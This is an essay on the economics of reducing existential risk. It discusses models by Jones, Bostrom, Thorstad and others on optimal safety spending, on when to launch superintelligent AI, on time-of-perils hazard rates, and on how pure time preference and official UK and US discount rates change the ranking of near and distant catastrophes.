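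Hardly anything is known about several of these inputs, so Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges he chose, and there are no data on how far spending a year's GDP would reduce the danger from AI. The simulations do show that a purely selfish population could have good reason to spend far more than any country now does.

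They also show how the best budget for a near threat depends on how far away it is. If the threat is five years away, the best budget is 16.9% of GDP a year, which adds up to less than one year's GDP. If it is twenty years away, the best budget is 10.2% a year, which adds up to about two years' GDP. The more distant threat therefore receives less each year but more in total, because people have longer to pay.

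Jones represents the population by a 40-year-old with forty years left to live. If the threat is ten years away, she has only thirty years to lose, so he lowers the value of her life from $10 million to $7.5 million. The same rule would bring the value to zero for a threat forty years away. But in the life-table estimate, people alive today would still lose more than a quarter as much in year 40 as in year 0, since many of them are children. A single middle-aged person is a reasonable stand-in for the next decade or so, but understates what people alive today would lose to later threats.

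### When concern for the living favours speed

Caring about people alive now can be a reason to spend more on safety, but it can also be a reason to run a risk sooner if the dangerous technology might save their lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside the future generations that he counted in 2012 and asks when existing people should want AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that such an AI could cure ageing.

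His simplest model compares launching the AI immediately with never launching it. People would live another forty years on average if it is never launched, and about 1,400 if the launch succeeds, because they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if success added only twenty years.

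When the choice is between dates, waiting makes the AI safer, but people die while they wait. It is worth waiting for as long as the fall in risk outweighs those deaths, and in Bostrom's basic model that means until the risk drops to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. People facing an initial risk of 50% should wait a little over nine years, while those facing 20% should wait eight months. They should accept a risk of 10% immediately.

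Someone who counts future generations would find this reckless. Fifty years of delay would mean about three billion deaths at today's death rate. But if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save a trillion of the 100 trillion future lives in the earlier asteroid calculation.

Pure time preference unexpectedly favours a later launch here, because it makes centuries of extra life less valuable. But if the AI would also make life much better, impatient people want that improvement soon, and a higher ρ can favour an earlier launch. Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have, which makes them more cautious. In a longer version of the model, safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly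 and then pausing for a few months or years before using the system widely.

The constant death rate of 1/40 shrinks the stake of existing people by 2.5% a year, as in the last column of the life-table estimates. This is accurate enough for delays of a few years, but over a century it leaves 8% of the original stake, when almost none would actually remain.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy on their own, partly because he has left out the interests of future generations. Anyone who thinks that only existing people matter can't use that defence, and would have to reject his assumptions about medicine or risk to avoid his conclusion.

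### Passing a cost-benefit test without coming first

American agencies value a life at $7 million or more, while mosquito nets save one for about $4,000. A measure can therefore easily pass an American cost-benefit test and still be an expensive way to save lives. Lowering the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation. If the package costs $400 billion, that is $80,000 a life, or $16,000 if it lowers the risk by 0.5 points. Someone who counts all living people equally has good reason to want the American government to fund the package, but should probably give their own money to the nets.

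AI safety might be an exception. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by 1 in 100,000, which saves 80,000 of the people alive today at $12,500 each. Ord's estimate of the danger is a hundred times as high, which would lower the cost to $125. Both figures assume the catastrophe happens immediately. If it were equally likely in every year of the century, people alive now would lose on average a little under 30% as many life-years, and the costs would rise to about $44,000 and $440. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, says that much depends on such estimates, and that anyone who rejects them is disagreeing about facts more than about the ethics of future people. Putting existential risk first requires either a high estimate of what AI safety work achieves or some concern for people who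 don't yet exist.

Counting only the living also changes the ranking among near threats, giving nuclear war a higher priority relative to an AI catastrophe than longtermists give it. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that it permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. If future generations don't count, a war that kills billions is nearly the worst possible outcome, even if the survivors rebuild.

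Another objection is that a government following this view would fund the cheapest measures and then stop. Shulman and Thornley accept this, but argue that the remaining measures would add little, partly because each measure reduces the benefit of the others. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's future, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance that it spreads, and early detection would halve the chance that it is fatal. Whichever measure came first would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, and the second would reduce it by only a quarter of a point.

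Whether this is "little" depends on what one counts. After both measures, a risk of 0.25% remains, and removing a tenth of it would save 25 billion lives in expectation if 100 trillion are at stake. The argument also gives only weak support for work on threats a century away. Even if future Americans count, a 7% discount rate reduces the present value of the $1.27 trillion benefit to about $1.5 billion if it arrives in year 100.

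### How far people's concern for their descendants reaches

People alive today care what happens after they die, and a government that acts on their values can take this into account. Shulman and Thornley use the term "altruistic willingness to pay" for the amount people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. There is some precedent for including it. When the US Department of Justice assessed rules on disabled access, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Lewis adds that extinction might harm the living in ways that a count of lost years doesn't include.

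In Jones's model, the best budget rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5% if people also value just one future generation as large as their own. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives makes little difference to the timing of AI, because the old want delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young want speed for their grandparents'. His reasoning doesn't apply to a choice between threats in year 10 and year 100. No grandparent alive today has anything to lose in year 100, so concern for relatives can only strengthen the case for working on the later threat.

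Today's babies will have their last grandchildren in about year 80. When threat B arrives in year 100, everyone born by year 80 will be at least 20. If the population then has the same size and mix of ages as now, these people will have about half of the life-years at stake, or 187 billion. This is an upper limit, because not all of them will be children or grandchildren of people alive today. If a year of their lives counted as much as a year of our own, B would be about two and a half times as important as A, and if it counted about a third as much, the two would be equal. So ordinary family feeling, if strong, can extend the horizon to a century or more, though nearly all the grandchildren will have died by about year 180.

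To pay for preventing threats that would arrive after everyone alive now has died, people would have to care about humanity's survival for its own sake. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. This suggests that many people do care about survival for its own sake to some degree, but because the answers changed so much with the wording, they are weak evidence of how much anyone would pay.

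Shulman and Thornley suggest, as an example, spending $5 a year for each American, or $1.65 billion in total, which is about 4% of the annual cost of their main package. They think this would be enough to build large refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A budget of that size has no fixed time horizon. It could pay for an asteroid search or a small research field, but not for an expensive programme against a threat two centuries away.

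## Discounting for the chance that humanity does not survive

Someone who counts every future life in full still has a reason to prefer benefits that come sooner, because humanity may not survive to receive the later ones. Suppose a government can save 100 people now, or build a sea wall that will save 105 people in year 100. If there is a 90% chance that anybody will be alive in year 100, the wall saves about 95 people in expectation, so saving the 100 now is better.

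For this reason, Stern's review of climate economics, which rejected impatience as a ground for discounting, still discounted future welfare at a hazard rate, λ, of 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of survival is 90% over a century and 37% over a millennium. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay, calculates that the chance falls to 0.7% over 5,000 years and to less than 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 years, which is about as long as people have already been farming. The essay considers the figure for a century plausible but those for longer periods much too low.

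The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, he puts it at 0.01% a year or less. At 0.01%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a millennium and a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the annual rate λ is constant, humanity can expect to last another 1/λ years, which is 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 at Ng's. With 100 million new lives a year, that means 100 billion future lives at Stern's rate and a trillion at Ng's, both far below the 100 trillion in the earlier asteroid calculation.

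Both rates are judgements. The record of natural catastrophes puts natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. Even Ng's rate is 87 times that limit, so nearly all of the risk in either figure must come from human activity, for which there is no comparable record.

### If the danger never falls

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines what a high hazard rate does to the value of preventing extinction. He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and nothing has any value after extinction. Humanity gets the value of this century with probability 1 − *r*, the value of the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

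*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The whole future is worth 4*v* if the risk is 20% a century, and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

Suppose a project lowers this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

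The result does not depend on the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points and protects a future worth 5*v*, while halving a 2% risk removes one point and protects a future worth 50*v*, so both are worth half a century of human life. Since *f* can't exceed 1, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century.

If we compare reductions of equal numbers of percentage points instead of equal fractions of the risk, a higher risk makes the work less valuable. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 0.2%. In this model, arguing that humanity is in great danger weakens the case for preventing extinction, because the people saved will probably die in some later catastrophe. People who make this argument usually mean to strengthen the case.

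Even one more century of human life has great value. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the total risk is 20% in every century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of ten billion lives each, so the money would save an expected 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. That is half the price of saving a life with mosquito nets, though Greaves and MacAskill calculated a far larger advantage.

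The model also shows what a project in a later century is worth. Humanity reaches century *k* with probability (1 − *r*)^(*k*−1), and from there the future looks just as it does today. Lowering the risk in century *k* by a fraction *f* is therefore worth

*fv*(1 − *r*)^(*k*−1)

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, a cut in that risk in the third century is worth 64% as much as the same cut now, and a cut in the tenth is worth 13%. A constant risk therefore favours work on nearer dangers, and more strongly the higher the risk is.

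This discount enters only through the factor *p* in the formula *p* × *f* × *L*. The unconditional probability of a catastrophe in century *k* is *r*(1 − *r*)^(*k*−1), and the loss is *v*/*r* regardless of the century. The 5% for threat B already includes this discount.

### Three mistakes in estimates of what is at stake

Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that published estimates of the value of preventing extinction are often too high by several orders of magnitude. The three mistakes are confusing risk over the whole future with risk in one century, ignoring background risk, and assuming that the population will stay as large as the Earth can support.

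Thorstad argues that Bostrom confuses the two kinds of risk when he claims that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The claim assumes that humanity will last a billion years, or ten million centuries, if it avoids the catastrophe. A constant risk would have to be about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6) for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Many people who worry about extinction put the present risk at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. Achieving Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require reducing the risk enormously in every century, and people today have little control over most of those centuries.

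This objection works only if later centuries are dangerous too. If the risk fell almost to zero after this century, lowering this century's risk by 1 in 100 million would raise the chance of lasting a billion years by nearly as much, and Bostrom's arithmetic would be about right.

Background risk is the risk from every danger that a project does not reduce. Thorstad starts with the 2017 biosecurity paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, from which Greaves and MacAskill took their pandemic figures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that the $250 billion lowers biological risk by 1% in every century for a million years. Thorstad adds the risk from other dangers, and then limits the benefit to the present century. Under one of the paper's three methods for estimating biological risk, the cost changes as follows.

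| What the money achieves | Total risk per century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% less biological risk in every century | Other dangers left out | $18 to $50 |
| 1% less biological risk in every century | 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| 1% less biological risk in this century only | 20% | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1% less biological risk in this century only | 1% | $1,800 to $5,000 |

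Thorstad's benchmark for the best work in global health is about $100 per year of life, and all three corrected figures are higher. But if the total risk is 1% a century, the method that gives the highest biological risk still gives a cost of $50 or less, even when the benefit lasts only one century.

The third mistake concerns population size. Women worldwide had more than five children each on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3, and in most rich countries the average has been below two for decades. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the global average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens, compared with the 50 quadrillion in William MacAskill's illustration of the long future.

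On this projection, the date of a catastrophe matters somewhat. If births fall from about 130 million a year to 100 million over the next century, more than 11 billion of those 20 to 30 billion people will be born before year 100, so a catastrophe in year 100 would prevent roughly half as many lives as one in year 10.

But nobody can forecast birth rates for thousands of years. Thorstad considers whether the decline might reverse because some groups keep having large families or because technology makes raising children easier, and he reports that many demographers doubt both. Even so, a 1% chance that humanity recovers and reaches the 100 trillion lives of the asteroid calculation would add a trillion lives in expectation, far more than the 30 billion.

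### If the danger passes

The results are very different if humanity is living through a time of perils. Suppose that three centuries each carry a 20% risk, and that humanity is almost safe if it survives them. The chance of reaching safety is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Cutting the first century's risk to 10% raises that chance by a factor of 1.125, to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 57.6%. Cutting the third century's risk to 10% instead has the same effect, because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

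The unconditional probabilities give the same answer once later risks are included. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% in the first century and 12.8% in the third. Halving the first removes ten percentage points, but the people saved have only a 64% chance of surviving the next two dangerous centuries, which reduces the gain to 6.4 points. Halving the third also removes 6.4 points, and no dangerous centuries follow it. For threat A, the correction for having to survive B was only about 5%. Here it is 36%, enough to cancel the whole advantage of the earlier threat.

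The one advantage of the earlier cut is that it protects the people who live in the first two centuries. If the risk after the third century is 0.1% a century, the safe future is worth 999*v*. Halving the first century's risk is then worth 64.2*v* and halving the third century's 64.0*v*, a difference of 0.3%.

This also explains why the date mattered when the danger never fell. In that case too, both cuts raise the chance of reaching every century from the third onwards by the same factor. But at a constant risk of 20% per century, the first two centuries contain 1.44*v* of a future worth only 4*v*, so the earlier cut makes a large difference by protecting them as well. The date of a cut matters more when a larger share of the future's value comes before the later date.

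If later centuries are more valuable, the date of a threat matters less, even if the danger never passes. Thorstad considers futures in which the tenth century, counting from the present one, is worth ten times as much as the first (linear growth) or a hundred times as much (quadratic growth). At a constant 20% risk per century, cutting the risk in the third century is worth 64% as much as cutting it in the first if all centuries have equal value. With linear growth it is worth 90% as much, and with quadratic growth 98%.

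*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report by Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, works in years rather than centuries, which allows a finer test. In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year afterwards, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the next five years is worth 28.6 years of life at the present level. By the same method, halving it for the last five years of the dangerous century is worth about 28.2, so delaying the protection by 95 years reduces its value by less than 2%.

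The product shows that the chance that humanity does not survive gives hardly any reason to put the nearer danger first. Work on the two dangers may still differ in other ways. The calculation compares equal fractional cuts, and such a cut may be easier to make in one century than in another. It also leaves out serial depth, nearsightedness and the amount of work other people will do, all of which affect *f*.

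How much any cut is worth depends on how long the danger lasts and how far it then falls. Thorstad calculates the value of lowering this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%:

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

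If humanity faces fifty dangerous centuries, it has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching safety, so what happens afterwards hardly matters. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

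### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will probably be even more powerful. Unless people get much better at protecting themselves, we should expect the risk to rise. He looks at three reasons to expect better protection.

One reason the risk might fall is that humanity may grow wiser, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped and Ord still hopes. Thorstad thinks this explanation lacks detail. If growing wiser meant that all countries acted together, a government with 5% of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect, and the governments of India and China, with more than 15% each, would have fewer than seven times as many. That might make them take extinction up to twenty times as seriously. But the risk would have to fall by a factor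 of 200 to go from 20% to 0.1%, and by a factor of 2,000 to reach 0.01%.

Another reason is economic. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled a society that divides its workers between producing goods, which raises existential risk, and producing safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, extra goods add less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they move workers into safety. The risk may rise for a while, but under some conditions it then falls towards zero fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

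Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. His two main objections are that the dangers people fear most come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. He also points out that the result assumes society divides its workers in the best possible way, whereas each country would rather let others pay for safety. The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answers the first objection by including the risk of developing a technology.

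The last reason he considers is that people may settle other planets. This would protect them against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. A few settlers on Mars would hardly stop an AI that had taken control of the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years, and the value of reducing risk today depends on the danger ending soon.

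Carl Shulman thinks that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons overlap with the ones Thorstad considers, but they are more specific:

- wealth and technology would protect people against natural disasters;
- cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases;
- neutral countries could survive a nuclear winter;
- local manufacturing would let a damaged economy recover;
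- space settlements would survive a disaster on Earth;
- AI systems that people can trust would stop those they can't;
- such systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for a very long time.

Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a state like this, and puts the remaining risk at around one in a million per century. A critic replied that hostile AI systems might still threaten a world with friendly ones, and that this alone could keep the risk at 1% to 5% per century. Shulman answered that friendly systems would by then have taken up the available resources, so any new hostile system would be vastly outnumbered.

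Thorstad sets AI aside because the question is too complicated for one paper. His objections to the other arguments are good, especially on space settlement, but they don't address Shulman's main reason. Shulman describes protections that could end the danger but gives no evidence that people will build them in time or keep them working. We can't settle the matter from history, because nobody has seen an advanced civilisation either reach safety or fail to.

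*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds a reason why the risk may fall even if humanity doesn't become wiser. Some dangers are transition risks, which come with a particular change and may end once humanity has survived it. If superintelligent AI is impossible, it poses no risk, and if people build it and survive, that risk may be over. Treating it as a danger that returns every century therefore exaggerates the total risk. This argument applies to dangers we can name, but new technologies may keep bringing new ones, and a series of transitions would look much like a constant risk.

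Muñoz Morán calculates how much the answer matters. He combines four paths for the risk with five for the value of the future, and calculates the value of a 0.01% relative reduction in the risk. The table shows twelve of the results for a reduction that lasts five years, measured in years of life at the present level.

| Path of the risk | Value stays constant | Value grows linearly | Value grows with the cube of time |
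|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.6 |
| One dangerous period, then low risk | 0.009 | 0.9 | 55,000 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 0.7 | 44,000 |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of about 100 million. A gradual decline in risk adds very little on Muñoz Morán's settings, so the risk has to fall soon and far to make much difference. A second dangerous period several centuries later lowers the value of present work by only about a fifth. He suspects that few actions lower the risk for more than fifty years, partly because somebody else would probably have done the same thing later.

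### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Either Shulman or Thorstad may be right about the future, and a sensible person will give each view some probability. To combine the two views, we need to average the chances of survival they imply. Averaging their hazard rates instead gives the wrong answer.

Suppose Stern's rate and Ng's are equally likely to be correct.

| Years from now | Chance of survival at 0.1% a year | At 0.01% a year | Average of the two | Constant rate with the same chance |
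|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 94.7% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 63.6% | 0.045% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 0.017% |

Over the next century, the right discount rate is close to the average of Stern's and Ng's rates, 0.055%. Over 10,000 years, it is much closer to Ng's lower rate. Humanity would almost certainly not survive that long if Stern's rate were correct, so anyone alive then could be practically certain that Ng's was. Using 0.055% for the whole 10,000 years would give a survival chance of 0.4%, which is about 45 times too low.

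Martin Weitzman published the general result in 1998. When people are uncertain which constant discount rate is right, the rate they should use falls towards the lowest one they consider possible as the date gets more distant. Ord applies this to extinction in Appendix A of *The Precipice* and concludes that we should discount the distant future as if we lived in the safest of the worlds we find plausible. Economists have disputed Weitzman's reasoning for interest rates, where a different rule for judging investments seems to give the opposite result. That dispute doesn't affect hazard rates, because if each of two rates has a 50% chance of being correct, the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances under each rate.

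But this kind of uncertainty adds less to the value of present work than to the expected length of the future. In the simple model, lowering this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv* whatever the constant risk is, so being unsure of the risk doesn't change that value. The worlds with the longest futures also have the least danger to remove. Uncertainty does change the value of a cut in a distant century, because that value depends on the chance that humanity survives until then. With the two rates in the table, a fractional cut a thousand years from now is worth 64% as much as the same cut today, compared with 37% at Stern's rate alone.

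Present work is much more valuable if there is some chance that the risk is high now and will fall. Suppose there is a 10% probability that a time of perils lasts two centuries and then leaves a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 90% probability that the risk stays at 20% per century for ever. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160*v* in the first case and 0.1*v* in the second, for an expected value of about 16*v*. Nearly all of that value comes from the less likely case, where it hardly matters when the risk is cut. So someone who is 90% sure that Thorstad is right about the hazard rate should still act mostly on the possibility that he is wrong.

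*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's survival for the very long term. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgement and 0.5% seemed too low. The exact figure isn't critical, because even at 0.5% the time of perils in this example would contribute 0.8*v*, eight times as much as the permanent danger. At one in a million, it would contribute almost nothing unless the safe future were vastly more valuable, and anyone who relied on such a small chance of such a large value would face the objection about fanaticism.

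### Whether fear of extinction weakens the will to prevent it

If people discount the future for the chance of extinction, learning that the chance is higher should make them less willing to invest in the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes that it also makes them less willing to invest in preventing extinction, which makes extinction even more likely.

In their model, there is a probability *m* each year that a given person dies and a probability *M* that everybody does. Someone who cares only about herself discounts the future at roughly *m* + *M*, because either event would kill her. Someone who cares about her family line as much as herself can count births as offsetting deaths. If the population is constant, each person who dies has a successor who enjoys the same consumption, so *m* drops out of the discount rate. But *M* remains, because having more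 children cannot protect a family against extinction.

Suppose that people live for 80 years on average, so *m* is 1.25% a year, and that they raise their estimate of *M* from 0.1% to 1%. A selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.35% to 2.25%, while the rate of someone who cares about her descendants rises from 0.1% to 1%. For her, the value of a benefit of $1 a year for as long as humanity lasts falls from about $1,000 to about $100. The model therefore implies that bad news about extinction most affects the people who cared most about the future.

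This account is convincing for ordinary long-term investment, such as planting forests, but less convincing for preventing extinction. In the model, *M* is constant and nobody can change it, so the model leaves out prevention. Growiec and Prettner infer the effect on prevention from the higher discount rate. They allow one exception: people might approve a measure if they believed it would lower the risk. But every measure to prevent extinction is meant to lower the risk, so the exception covers the cases the paradox is about.

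If people can lower the risk permanently, much of the paradox remains. Lowering a yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% forever would extend humanity's expected future from 100 years to 111. Lowering it from 0.2% to 0.1% would extend the future from 500 years to 1,000, so the same reduction is worth far more in the safer world. If a fractional cut lasts only one century, the paradox disappears, because the cut is worth *fv* at any level of risk.

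If the danger is temporary, a higher risk can strengthen the incentive to reduce it. With one dangerous century, cutting the risk by a given fraction saves twice as many expected lives when the risk is 20% as when it is 10%. With *N* dangerous centuries, each with risk *r*, the part of the cut's value that comes from reaching safety is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1), which rises with the risk until *r* reaches 1/*N* and then falls. The turning point is a risk of 50% for two dangerous centuries and 20% for five. Ng found in 2016 that a higher probability of extinction may increase or decrease our willingness to reduce it.

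Growiec and Prettner also offer their result as part of the reason governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. Yet they say most politicians act as if the risk were close to zero, and a danger people ignore can't make them impatient. The effect would be small anyway for people who are already impatient for other reasons. Economic models typically use a discount rate of about 5% a year, but experiments find individual rates averaging about 33%, and adding even a full percentage point for extinction would make little difference at that rate.

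## How the choice of discount rate changes the ranking

Suppose that humanity enjoys the same amount of welfare, *v*, in every year it survives, and that a catastrophe ends it in year *T*. The loss is the welfare of all the later years, which we have to reduce for two reasons. With a rate of pure time preference ρ, welfare in year *t* has a weight of e^(−ρ*t*). Something else might also have ended humanity later, so if the hazard rate is λ, the chance that anyone would have been alive *s* years after the catastrophe is e^(−λ*s*). Adding up all the years after *T* gives

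present value of the loss = *v* × e^(−ρ*T*) / (ρ + λ)

The denominator comes from summing an amount that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. If it shrinks by 1% a year, the total is about 100 times the first year's amount.

To compare threat A (a 1% risk in year 10) with threat B (a 5% risk in year 100), we multiply each loss by the threat's unconditional probability, *p*. Both losses contain *v* and (ρ + λ), which cancel when we divide one by the other:

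importance of B / importance of A = (*p*_B / *p*_A) × e^(−ρ(*T*_B − *T*_A))

*p* already includes the chance of surviving until the threat arrives, so multiplying by e^(−λ*T*) as well would count survival twice. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, this mistake would make B look 4.6 times as important as A instead of five times. At 1% a year, B would look only twice as important.

The table shows how ρ affects the comparison between the two threats. It uses a hazard rate of 0.01% a year and measures losses in years of life for all humanity at the present level of welfare.

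| ρ per year | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | B's importance relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years | 500 years | 5 |
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 41 | 4.6 |
| 0.5% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.06 |

These figures assume constant welfare and a constant hazard rate. If welfare grew by 1% a year, because there were more people or their lives got better, a ρ of 1.5% would affect the ranking only as much as 0.5% does in the table. If the hazard rate fell after year 100, B would matter more, because its survivors would have a safer future than the survivors of A. With a fall from 0.22% to 0.01% a year and a ρ of 1%, B would matter about 13% more.

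### Where the order reverses

The two threats are equally important when

ρ = ln(*p*_B / *p*_A) / (*T*_B − *T*_A)

The break-even discount rate for A and B is ln 5 divided by 90, or about 1.8% a year. B ranks first at any lower rate and A at any higher one. Only the gap between the dates matters, so the break-even rate would be the same for threats in years 110 and 200.

| Gap between the threats | Later threat twice as probable | Five times | Twenty times |
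|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.9% | 16% | 30% |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 5.4% | 10% |
| 90 years | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 300 years | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Doubling the gap between two threats halves the reversal rate, the discount rate at which their ranking flips, but doubling the later threat's probability only adds a fixed amount to it. A higher probability therefore has a hard time offsetting a long gap. But when the gap is ten years, only a very high discount rate could overturn even a twofold difference in probability.

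Most values seriously proposed for ρ leave B ahead of A. B is 3.2 times as important as A at 0.5%, the median recommendation in the survey of economists, 1.9 times at the mean recommendation of 1.1%, and 1.3 times at Nordhaus's 1.5%. So people who disagree about whether ρ should be zero can still agree on how to rank these two threats, but they would disagree if the threats were three hundred years apart.

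The effect of the work can matter more than any of these rates. If equal numbers of people work on each threat every year from now on, diminishing returns make work on A twice as valuable as work on B when ρ is zero, and about five times as valuable when ρ is 1%. In that case no positive discount rate reverses the order, because discounting only increases A's advantage.

### The rates governments use

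Officials usually discount at 3% or more, which would put A first. But most of that rate comes from factors other than pure time preference.

The British rates come from the Green Book, the government's manual for judging whether public projects are worth their cost. According to HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued in February, the standard rate of 3.5% a year had three parts:

- 0.5% for pure time preference;
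- 1% for catastrophes and other risks that project appraisals normally leave out;
- 2% because people expect to be richer later (η of 1 times growth of 2%).

The 3.5% rate was for money. For effects on life and health, officials left out the 2% that accounted for rising wealth and used 1.5%. Both rates fell for benefits more than thirty years away, to allow for uncertainty about the future.

The government has since lowered the standard rate. The Treasury had asked two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review it, and they reported in June 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, the Chancellor confirmed a new headline rate of 3% in the autumn Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

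In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) left pure time preference at 0.5%, lowered expected growth to 1.5% and raised η to 1.25. They subtracted half a percentage point for possible economic disasters, checked the result against bond yields and other evidence, and arrived at a discount rate of 2% for risk-free benefits. They added 1 percentage point for the typical project, because its benefits tend to be largest when people are already well off.

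They proposed a lower starting rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that do the most good when society is in serious trouble. Pandemic preparedness is one of their examples. They reason that help is worth more to people who have become poor. This argument fits a pandemic that leaves survivors in a ruined economy better than it fits extinction, since preventing extinction preserves good years as well as bad ones.

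In the United States, the White House budget office issues the equivalent guidance, Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies should discount at both 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision replaced these rates with 2%, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version. American agencies usually convert lives into money and then discount that money like any other benefit.

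The next table applies these rates to threats A and B. The rows marked "proposed" show the review's recommendations, which the Treasury may not have adopted for every kind of project.

| Official rate | Meant for | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK standard, February 2026 | Money | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.36 |
| UK health, February 2026 | Lives and health | 1.5% | 1.29% | 1.07% | 1.6 |
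| UK standard, proposed | Money, including lives priced in money | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.52 |
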